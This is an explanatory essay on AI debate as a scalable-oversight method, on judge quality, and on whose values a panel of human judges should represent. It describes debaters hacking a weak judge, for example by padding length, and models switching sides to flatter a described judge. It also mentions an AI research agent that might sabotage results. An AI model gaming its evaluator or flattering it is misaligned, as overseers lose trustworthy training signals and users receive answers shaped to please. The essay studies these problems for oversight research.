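# Choosing representative human judges for AI debate and oversight

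## What does the judge do in AI debate?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the winner receives a reward that shapes its later behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), three researchers at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped it would let a person of ordinary ability get honest answers from a far more capable system.

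AI debate was meant to address a problem usually called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgement. For an easy task, a person can demonstrate what to do and the system copies her. For a harder one, she may be unable to do the task but still able to recognise when it has been done well, so she rates the system's attempts. Other tasks are too hard for her to do or check. In a 2018 talk on the same research, Askell gave the example of an AI system that runs a large set of industrial robots, where no observer could say whether the robots were doing a good job overall. A rater can still give a rating in such a case, and the system will still be trained on it.

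Debate adds a second AI system as a critic, which has a reason to show the judge flaws in the first system's answer that she can't see herself. The first system can then challenge the criticism, and so on, until the dispute is narrow enough for her to check herself.

### One debate, from question to reward

The protocol of Irving and colleagues has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
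2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction, and the one they suggest is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would probably choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so Alaska looks better. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind, so she resigns and the judge declares Bob the winner.

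Only Bob's moves earn the reward, so the training algorithm makes play like his more likely and play like Alice's less likely. Over many debates, a debater that opens with a beatable answer keeps losing, so the system learns to open with the answer that would survive a debate. After training, the system can state its opening answer without a debate. The judge is no longer involved by then, and she influences the answer only through the decisions she made during training.

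The scheme is attractive in theory for two reasons. First, a debate is short, because it follows one line of argument and leaves the rest of the tree of possible arguments unexplored. If both players are strong, that single line is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go masters is better from one game between them. Second, it may be harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and they treat it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

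Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. In the analogy, a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge, taking a question q and returning yes or no. Alone, H can settle only easy questions, by computing H(q). If one AI system supplies evidence x, the answer is yes whenever ∃x H(q, x), meaning that H accepts some x. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that for some x, H accepts whatever the reply. Longer debates add more alternating ∃ and ∀ steps. They prove that for any problem in PSPACE (roughly, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time), one can choose a fast judge H such that optimal play gives the right answer. The proof lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, but nobody has that freedom with human judges. The answer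 depends on H in every one of these formulas, so two judges can reach different answers to the same question.

The outcome of the holiday debate also depends on the judge. A judge who has had bad luck with passport offices may not accept Bob's last line, in which case Alaska wins. Askell's talk has a similar example about buying a bicycle, in which one debater wins by saying that the red road bike is easier to ride on the local hills. That buyer cares more about the hills than about saving $100, but the debater would lose with the same true statement if the buyer lived in a flat city.

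Step 5 makes no reference to the truth, so the debaters learn whatever wins with this judge, including how to exploit any weak spot the judge has. A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows this. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing a total of six of its pixels to a judge, which was a simple image classifier. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread across the digits, but in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only inked pixels, which prevented the honest player from pointing to the blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

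The same problem arose in a much larger experiment with language. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems while a second copy criticised the solutions before a weaker AI judge. In early runs, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words on the critic stopped this. With the limits in place, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than in comparison runs without a critic, where it soon began to reward wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues still think that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless designers restrict the players. This failure, in which a debater wins through the judge's errors instead of by being right, is usually called judge hacking.

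### Consultancy and human feedback

Debate is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Each rater judges an answer without an opposing debater to point out what is wrong with it.

Experimenters imitate that situation with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues (2023) established in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) assign a single AI adviser an answer, which may be wrong, and the adviser tries to persuade the judge of it. The judge asks probing questions for as many rounds as a debate would last, then chooses an answer. Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate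 after debate than after consultancy, and that their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

A recent experiment with members of the public supports the same conclusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but showed no detectable change with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Consultancy is a harsher test than ordinary feedback, because the experimenters order the adviser to defend a falsehood in some sessions and real training does not. Results for debate are also mixed elsewhere, and several early experiments with short debates found no gain for the judge. Training the debaters seems to help, at least in the reading-comprehension setting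 where Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model by having it debate itself.

### Why a model usually sits in the judge's chair

Reinforcement learning requires very many verdicts. Askell mentions that AlphaGo Zero played nearly 5 million games of Go in training. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people to supply millions to tens of millions of short interactions. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) measure a debate protocol by how much of the transcript the judge has to inspect, because human time is among the most expensive resources in the process.

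The 2018 paper already described the standard solution, a judge model. People judge some debates, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and the model then judges most of the rest. Irving and colleagues expected this to be feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, so the judge model could be weaker than the debaters and need less data. One can check how faithful the model is by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

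Many current experiments use an off-the-shelf language model as the judge, with no human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues kept such a judge fixed throughout training. They sampled its verdict eight times on each debate and based the rewards on the average, so a solver who won six of the eight votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle or exploitable. How well a judge model can stand in for a varied group of people is a separate and harder question. Somebody's judgement sets the standard with either kind of judge, and for a model trained on human verdicts, it is the judgement of the people who supplied them, however few they were.

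### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and Askell wrote their 2019 article to recruit social scientists, and it is still the fullest early account of what debate requires of a human judge. They describe debate as an amplifier of the judge's dispositions. If a judge has a bias but is willing to drop it when someone points it out, her debates may become less biased, because pointing it out helps an honest debater win. If she enjoys having her bias confirmed, debaters will confirm it more, because that is how they win. In that case, they write, the best debating strategy could be quite malicious.

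If this picture is right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Askell's version of the threshold covers "rationality and goodness", so it concerns character as well as skill. Irving and Askell acknowledge that the threshold is an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above or below it. The zone between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

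Kenton and colleagues have since found a little evidence for the threshold idea, though only with judge models and on mathematics. When they weakened the judge further, the debaters learned to exploit it sooner, as the idea predicts. Adding a round of debate made up for the weaker judge. So if there is a threshold, it probably depends on both the judge and the debate format, and a designer can adjust either.

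An informal trial by Irving and Askell suggests the same for people. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson who was present throughout. The layperson sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question that the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates prove nothing, as Irving and Askell acknowledge, but misunderstanding is a common way for a judge to fail.

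Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges", with whom honesty would be a debater's best strategy. They took the idea from forecasting, where Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and who kept it up for years. These "superforecasters" improved with practice and did better still in teams. Judging skill is hard to measure because an experimenter needs ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the verdict, and debate is meant for questions that have none. Tests therefore have to start with checkable questions and rely on the skill carrying over to the rest. Later experiments have examined whether skilled or expert judges decide more accurately.

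Irving and Askell raise two reservations about this programme, and both deserve more attention than the article gives them. The first is that they mainly discuss aligning AI to one person's values, because even that is hard. They consider the group case no less important, and they expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing however much they reflect. The second concerns skill filters, which are tests or rules that admit only judges who meet some standard. A filter might compare a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges or recognised experts. Irving and Askell warn that any such filter needs careful scrutiny because it could bias the choice of judges.

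These reservations are connected. Each time the standard for judges' skill is raised, the change may also affect whose values the AI learns to satisfy, if people's values differ and vary with whatever the filter selects for. Filtering for skill could not harm anyone's representation if all judges shared one set of values. The superjudge programme needs filters, so its researchers will have to address the group case before long.

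### What a safety argument asks of the judges

The most detailed argument so far that debate could make a system safe depends explicitly on judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in this case is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument requires that the agent has learned the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the agent's behaviour stays consistent in use, and that the setting can tolerate a few mistakes. Its key assumptions also include "good human input".

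That assumption has two parts, because Buhl and colleagues expect a model to act as the judge. The human judgement must have limited systematic error about the world, and the judge model must have limited systematic error about the human judgement. Random errors should average out over training. But debaters can learn to exploit a systematic error, which many judges make in the same direction, and adding more judges of the same kind won't remove it. Irving (2025) makes the same distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* and counts the training of judges as part of the design of a debate system.

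Evidence for the human half of the argument is hard to get. Researchers can compare judges' verdicts in mathematics with known answers, but success there may not carry over to questions without known answers. For those questions, the best available check is whether judges show biases that psychologists already know about. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the argument, and they list "finding the right number and type of judges" among the possible improvements. Their scheme also allows the human judgement to be an average or a sample of several people's judgements. They can leave open which people, because they restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude any question that involves a value judgement.

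## When does it matter whose values the judge holds?

How much the judge's values matter depends on the kind of question being debated. Buhl and colleagues could leave open whose judgement trains their research agent because they kept value judgements out of its work. Developers of a general assistant can't, since the public will ask it about ethics and politics as well as facts.

### Checkable facts, contested facts and values

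Many factual questions have an answer that an experimenter can look up and that few judges care about in advance, such as what a character does in a short story or the solution to a mathematics problem. Two judges with opposite politics should reach the same verdict on such a question if they read equally carefully, so an experimenter can assess judges by their accuracy.

Contested facts also have a correct answer, but judges already hold strong beliefs about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using judges with mainstream or sceptical views. After a debate the judges were right 70.1% of the time, and the effect of debate varied with the type and strength of their earlier beliefs. Carro and colleagues (2026) had about half their judges begin with a true general belief about the topic and half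 with a false one. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. This balance let the experimenters count the judges whom debate corrected separately from those whom it misled. A lopsided judge pool adds systematic error on contested facts, but judges are still assessed on accuracy, and experimenters can measure the error because they know the answer.

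Questions about values have no answer key against which to score a judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. One dilemma asked whether a teacher should ignore a student's cheating in an exam, knowing that the student has had a hard time and needs to pass. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what the teacher should do, because one cares more about fairness to the other students and the second cares more about mercy. The experimenters could count how often each debater won, but they couldn't compute the judge's accuracy.

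According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, debate works only if truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. In the teacher's dilemma, neither side is the truthful one, so the usual reason for trusting debate doesn't apply. An honest debater can still expose a false claim about the school's rules.

Real questions often mix facts and values, and Irving and Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model. They also describe questions whose correct answer depends on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. Returning at least half may be right in one community, and an experimenter can check this by asking earlier players how much a person should return. The answer may be different in another community, so the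 question has a ground truth only once someone has chosen the population.

Some value questions can also be partly tested. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and found that those with White-sounding and African American-sounding names got responses at different rates. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it, so a judge whose verdict changes when only the name changes has made a mistake.

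Theorists of debate acknowledge this mixture without resolving it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives "inherently subjective or fuzzy" task descriptions as a reason human verification is needed, but then describes debate as an argument about whether an output is correct.

### An agenda that assumes a right answer

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the same assumption explicitly. It addresses how to train a model well on the judgements of people who make systematic errors and know less than the model does. It stipulates that the model's outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately.

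This assumption is sensible for much of the work. One of the agenda's examples is a judge who reads some code and can't tell whether it will run. The code will either run or fail, so researchers can test which kinds of help make the judge more accurate. UK AISI suggests giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers, letting raters talk before they answer, and allowing them more time.

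The assumption leaves out disagreement in which nobody has made a mistake. The proposed remedies have a different effect in those cases. Weighting judges by confidence helps on a factual question if confident people are more often right. On the teacher's dilemma, confidence measures conviction, so weighting by it gives the most say to the people with the fewest doubts. The agenda does list "moral blind spots" among the sources of error, and some moral disagreement probably is error of that sort. But a researcher needs a standard for calling a particular view a blind spot, and the agenda doesn't provide one.

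One candidate for a kind of ground truth on value questions is reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell describe as the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and her biases pointed out to her. That answer would be knowable in theory, if not in practice, but it would be true only of that person. Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing even under these conditions, so a developer would still have to decide whose equilibrium to aim for.

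### How a 40% minority disappears

Suppose 60% of a population favours answer A to a value question and 40% favours answer B. For each debate, the developer draws one judge at random from the whole population, so the judge pool is perfectly representative. Suppose also that no argument changes anyone's mind.

A debater who argues for A then wins 60% of the time, and one who argues for B wins 40%. If a debater chooses its side first and picks A with probability p, it wins with probability

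0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

This is largest when p = 1. A debater that mirrored the population by arguing for A in 60% of debates would win 52% of them. Arguing for A every time would win 60%, so training pushes the debater towards doing that. The trained system then gives answer A to everyone, and its behaviour does not reflect the view of the other 40% of the population, even though they gave 40% of the verdicts.

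If judges split 51 to 49 in favor of A, the best strategy is still to argue for A every time, though training may take longer to find it because the advantage is small. When there are two answers, the composition of the pool therefore affects the final result only if it changes which answer has the majority. If recruitment lowered A's share of the judges from 60% to 51%, nothing would change in the end, but a further fall to 49% would reverse every answer. A modest bias in recruitment is thus more likely to change the result when the judges are closely divided.

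The least realistic assumption is that arguments move nobody. Relaxing it may change which side wins, but the system will still never give the losing side's answer. If B's debater can convert a net of more than one in six of A's supporters, B passes 50% and the system learns to answer B every time. Some evidence suggests that judges are hard to move on such questions. In 2025, Carro and colleagues had an AI judge decide 24 debates on each dilemma, between different pairs of models arguing simultaneously. On average, it gave the same verdict in 84.5% of the debates on a dilemma. They suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. However, the judge was a single language model, and some positions may be easier to defend.

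Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They study a training game in which two models each try to produce the response that raters prefer. Debate reduces to this game when arguments have no effect. The best strategy settles on a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to each of the others. Such a response always exists when there are two answers and no tie, but it may not exist when there are three or more, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best strategy is then to vary the response, which preserves some minority preferences. Under their model of how people rank responses, a majority favourite becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. This is little help in a debate between two fixed answers, and a system that varies its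 answers at random doesn't necessarily give each person the one she favours.

### Why learned scores follow a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when raters want different things, the standard method of learning scores from human feedback ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. The scoring model is given the responses but not who compared them, so it has to merge conflicting preferences into one number for each response.

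An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses an equivalent version that awards points by rank. With three options, each rater gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

With only A and B on offer, the Borda count agrees with the majority and A wins. Now add a compromise, C. The 60% rank the answers A, C, B, and the 40% rank them C, B, A. For every 100 people the points are:

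| Answer | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The compromise wins, although 60% of people prefer A to it. The game that Liu and colleagues study would settle on A with the same population. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrow majority, and that critics say it rewards bland answers. They also note that many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict. This produces another rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins and would choose A here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every training objective of this kind contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anybody chose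 it.

The theorem probably applies to debate when a judge model learns from the verdicts of many different people to score each answer separately. It applies less directly to a judge model that reads both sides together and predicts the winner. It also assumes unlimited data and a scoring model that can assign any score to any response. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which a more restricted model ranks one response above another even though every rater preferred the lower-ranked one.

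Judges can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the compromise least and ranked the answers A, B, C, the totals would be 120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C, and A would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much anybody cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80% of users are well off and lose one point each from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain ten points each, showing it would help by 1.2 points per user on average but lose four comparisons out of five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. A debate verdict has the same defect, because it only records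 a choice between two sides. The researchers also warn that a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be quite dangerous.

### Debaters that know who is judging

In the 60/40 example, a debater can't win more than 60% of the time because it doesn't know which judge it will face. If it knew each judge's view and chose its side first, it could win every debate by arguing for A to A's supporters and for B to B's.

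Carro and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models will use information about a judge's outlook when they have it. They put 300 questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. They then told each model that it would have to persuade a judge, described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's earlier answer, and let the model choose which side to defend. For instance, one model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models switched sides far more often with such a description than without one.

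The described judges were fictional, and the real judge was another language model instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore measured which side debaters choose, not whether flattering a judge helps them win. The debaters won more often when they defended the position they had started with. That may be because their arguments were better, or because the judge was a similar kind of model and shared many of their positions. The experiment did not train any of the four debaters to debate. Such training would reward flattery whenever it won.

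Hiding the judge's identity from the debaters prevents them from flattering her, but it also brings back the 60/40 result, in which everyone gets the majority's answer. Whether minority views stay in the training signal then depends on how the developer combines the judges' verdicts.

### Deferring when people disagree

Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system need not settle disagreements between people to be aligned. They would count it as aligned if it recognises when it is uncertain and picks actions that work out acceptably either way. When a question depends on a disagreement between people, the system could look for an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or return the question to people for more deliberation. If the decision might be catastrophic, it could wait. They accept that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve left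 or right, but they think inaction is usually a safe fallback because it resembles a world without powerful AI.

The proposal needs a way to detect disagreement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues offer one that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that the ratings conflict. They tested the method on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. In one version, the responses themselves accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when each set of ratings was used alone. They then judged responses by the bottom of their range, so that a response had to do tolerably well on both criteria. On prompts designed to provoke harm, doing this with another version of the method reduced how often the model preferred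 a harmful response to a safe one, from 25% under standard training to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. This is encouraging for acting cautiously under disagreement, although the conflict was between two instructions and not between people with different values.

Debate training alone won't produce deference. The original example could include a third answer, D, which says that people disagree and leaves the matter open. If everyone ranked D second, A would still beat it by 60 to 40 and would win the Borda count with 120 points to D's 100. A debater that defers will lose to one that takes the majority's side unless the developer tells judges to reward deference or builds it in separately.

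Inaction also often favours one side. The chatbot that stays silent about the Pell Grant does what its well-off users want, and a teacher who puts off a decision about the cheating student has ignored the cheating for now. Deferring makes most sense for rare decisions with high stakes and a tolerable status quo. It makes less sense for an assistant that answers questions all day, because nearly every value question divides people to some extent. Someone also has to make a value judgement about how much disagreement should trigger deferral.

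Deferring also does not remove the need for representative judges, because a system can only detect disagreements that exist among its judges. If ten judges are drawn from the 60/40 population, the chance that all of them favour A is about 0.6%. If recruitment has cut B's supporters to 5% of the pool, that chance rises to about 60%, and the question will usually look settled.

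## Which people should the judges represent?

A developer has to decide whose disagreements count before a debate system can reflect them. UK AISI's agenda postpones this decision by assuming that a right answer exists. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, addresses it directly, listing "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI.

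*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the problem into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one view that the AI can act on (aggregation). In a debate system, the developer decides standing by choosing a target population. The debate and verdict measure those people's views, and the training rule aggregates them. The 60/40 example took standing for granted by drawing judges from "the whole population" without saying which population.

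Baum's main claim is that designers can't hand these decisions to the AI or to the public. A vote can settle who may vote in the future, but somebody has to choose the first electorate. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. A panel of judges could likewise debate who should be a judge, but its answer would depend on who was already on it.

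### Four candidate populations

The system's users are the most obvious people for the judges to represent, because they read its answers and usually know better than an outsider what they need from it. But a system's behaviour also affects people who never use it. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% with the car's programming. The occupants gain from speed and are the only people with a say in it, while almost everyone else bears the pollution.

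Some users are also far more active than others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it to be obscene. Baum thinks one vote per person might have given a better result. A developer who wants the judges to represent users still has to decide whether a person who uses the system all day should count for more than one who uses it once a month.

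The judges could also represent a country's citizens, who already make binding decisions together. Most people accept that boundary, and a census describes who is inside it. However, people use AI systems across borders, and a panel of Americans has no obvious authority over the answers that someone in Kenya receives. Electorates also leave out children, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Baum points out that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, so excluding them could shift a chatbot's values.

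The people a decision affects have perhaps the strongest claim in principle. Baum traces this claim to the idea behind "no taxation without representation", that individuals should have a say in decisions that affect them. This would give the car's neighbours a voice. But nobody can list the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends on what the system does, which depends on the verdicts of judges the developer hasn't chosen yet. For a widely used system, the list might include nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born. Baum discusses letting a living person act as a proxy for those who can't speak for themselves. A debate judge could try to decide as a future person would wish, but no one could ask that person whether the judge had guessed right.

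Having the judges represent everyone alive avoids favouring any group. Baum cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI's programmers have no special claim to a bigger vote than everybody else. The same reasoning counts against giving the whole vote to one company's customers or one country's citizens, and it is most compelling for a system powerful enough to change everybody's life. The strongest objection is that a single world panel would impose one answer on communities that reasonably want different ones, as in the trust game, where the fair amount to return varies from place to place. A panel of 1,000 drawn in proportion to world population would have about 40 Americans and eight Britons, so almost everyone judging a question about British manners would be from elsewhere. Even this panel would exclude future generations and animals, and Baum fears that living people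 would give their interests little weight.

No single population seems right for every question. For example, users should mostly decide how chatty an assistant is, but non-users should also have a say in whether it writes propaganda aimed at them. A developer could keep several pools of judges and send each debate to the most suitable one. That would help, although whoever sorted the questions would be deciding whose views count on each one.

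### What it means to represent someone

Suppose the developer has chosen to represent the adults of one country. Judges might share those adults' traits, such as age and region, which is demographic representativeness. They might share the adults' opinions, so that a panel of judges would split the way a good poll does. Or they might reach the conclusions that the adults would reach after hearing the same arguments. The last two are both forms of value representativeness, but they can differ, since hearing the arguments may change people's opinions.

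Traits such as age and region are the easiest to check, because the developer can record them before judging starts. They matter partly because people may trust a panel that resembles them. But a panel could match the census on age and region and still consist of people who are unusually keen on AI.

Opinions are closer to what a developer wants, but many people have no opinion on the questions that debaters would argue about, and the opinions they do have depend on how someone asks. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. Their discount rates ranged from −6%, which means caring more about the future than the present, to infinity, which means not caring about the future at all. Some of this spread came from what was at stake, such as money or health, but Baum thinks much of it came from the methods of measurement. He also imagines an environmentalist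 who drives fast. Her answers to a questionnaire and a recording of her driving would suggest opposite values, and someone could argue that either set is the true one.

Representing the views people would hold after hearing the arguments suits debate best, because the judge always hears the arguments before she decides. A developer who only wanted first opinions could run a poll, which would be cheaper. Suppose 60% of the public would tell the teacher to ignore the student's cheating, but only 45% would still say so after learning that the school lets struggling students resit the exam. A panel that split 45 to 55 after the debate would disagree with the poll but still represent the public well, because the public would have split the same way with the same information.

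Philosophers call the result of such a process an idealised preference. In Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is and "had grown up farther together". Debate is much more modest, because a real person hears the arguments and nobody has to extrapolate what she would have concluded.

Idealised views are not obviously better than the views people already hold. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Few people hold that view before reflecting, and Baum doubts that reflection improved Benatar's views. Deliberating in a group has other problems, such as groupthink and favouritism towards insiders.

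Baum also notes that someone has to decide how long the idealisation should run. This is a practical problem for debate. A person who has heard one debate has an informed view on one question. After 500 debates she may be much better at spotting a misleading quotation, so a developer would want to keep her. But she may also have changed in ways nobody asked for. For instance, she might have come to prefer principles that are easy to state and defend, and so have less patience with mercy. Her verdicts would then show what the public might think after hearing 500 debates, which almost no member of the public will ever do.

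Arguably, she still represents the public if other people would change in the same way. That is a fair defence of her judgement, but it may not satisfy people who have to live with answers they reject. It also assumes that she changed her mind for good reasons. Debaters on value questions are rewarded for persuading, so some of the change may come from rhetoric. Limiting how long a judge serves on value questions, while keeping experienced judges for factual ones, would reduce the drift, though newcomers may be easier to fool.

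### Majorities, rights and the people affected

A panel can represent a population accurately and still be wrong. If most people in the population are prejudiced against a minority, representative judges will reward a debater that appeals to the prejudice. Baum quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences", in which case including everyone could make an AI's behaviour much worse.

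One response is to put certain rights beyond the judges' reach, as many national constitutions protect rights from ordinary majorities. The developer could refuse to put some questions to debate, or instruct judges to reject any answer that violates a listed right. Whoever writes the list must commit to a moral view that the judges did not supply. Baum makes a related point that anyone who says the "wisdom of the crowd" gives better moral answers needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd. The same is true of anyone who says that a crowd got a question of rights wrong. But designers already make moral choices when they decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and Baum thinks that defending a fixed ethical view outright may be no harder than defending those choices.

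The philosopher Iason Gabriel has a different reply, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for its method. Gabriel argues that AI developers should look for principles that are "widely held to be fair" rather than for the true moral theory, using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who disagree with the principles may still accept them if the procedure was fair. This is persuasive for questions such as how blunt a chatbot should be, but much less so for someone whose basic rights were voted down, since a fair count doesn't make the loss any smaller. Baum would add that people can disagree about what makes a procedure fair, because its rules on standing already favour some of them.

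Some questions also seem to belong to a particular group. How a chatbot should talk about deafness matters far more to deaf people than to anyone else, but a panel that matched the general population would include very few of them. This is an objection to the choice of population, and the developer can meet it by drawing the panel from the people affected. Those people often have opposing interests, though. Tenants and landlords are both affected by advice about evictions, and a panel with equal numbers of each would give different verdicts from one that matched their shares of the population. Having a stake can also distort judgement, as with the car's occupants who want to go faster.

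Representation is therefore a good default when a community could reasonably choose either way, but it is not enough on its own when one side could lose something that no vote should take away. Two AI companies have had to make this distinction in practice.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained models on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare possible responses, and the partners wanted to see what would happen if the public wrote the list. They had to choose a target population, even though the exercise involved no debates between AI systems.

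Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and geography. They left out race because their survey company couldn't track it. They also screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this screen had produced poor data. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but this is weak support because the other 42% had not. In effect, the constitution represents American adults who had been following AI, and the screen selected mildly for skill.

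Participants voted on one another's proposals with Polis, an online tool for finding areas of agreement. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. The software then sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

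score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

"Collective Constitutional AI" kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement's score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates, so one supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72 and just misses. A statement can pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it, so a large group cannot outvote a small one.

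The rule protects minorities by leaving out whatever divides the groups. This excluded little here, because participants agreed on most things. On the median statement, the share who agreed and the share who disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. But it is easy to agree with general proposals such as "AI should be respectful". Judges in a debate must decide particular cases, such as the cheating student, where fairness and kindness may require different decisions.

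About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did about equally well on language and math tests, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.

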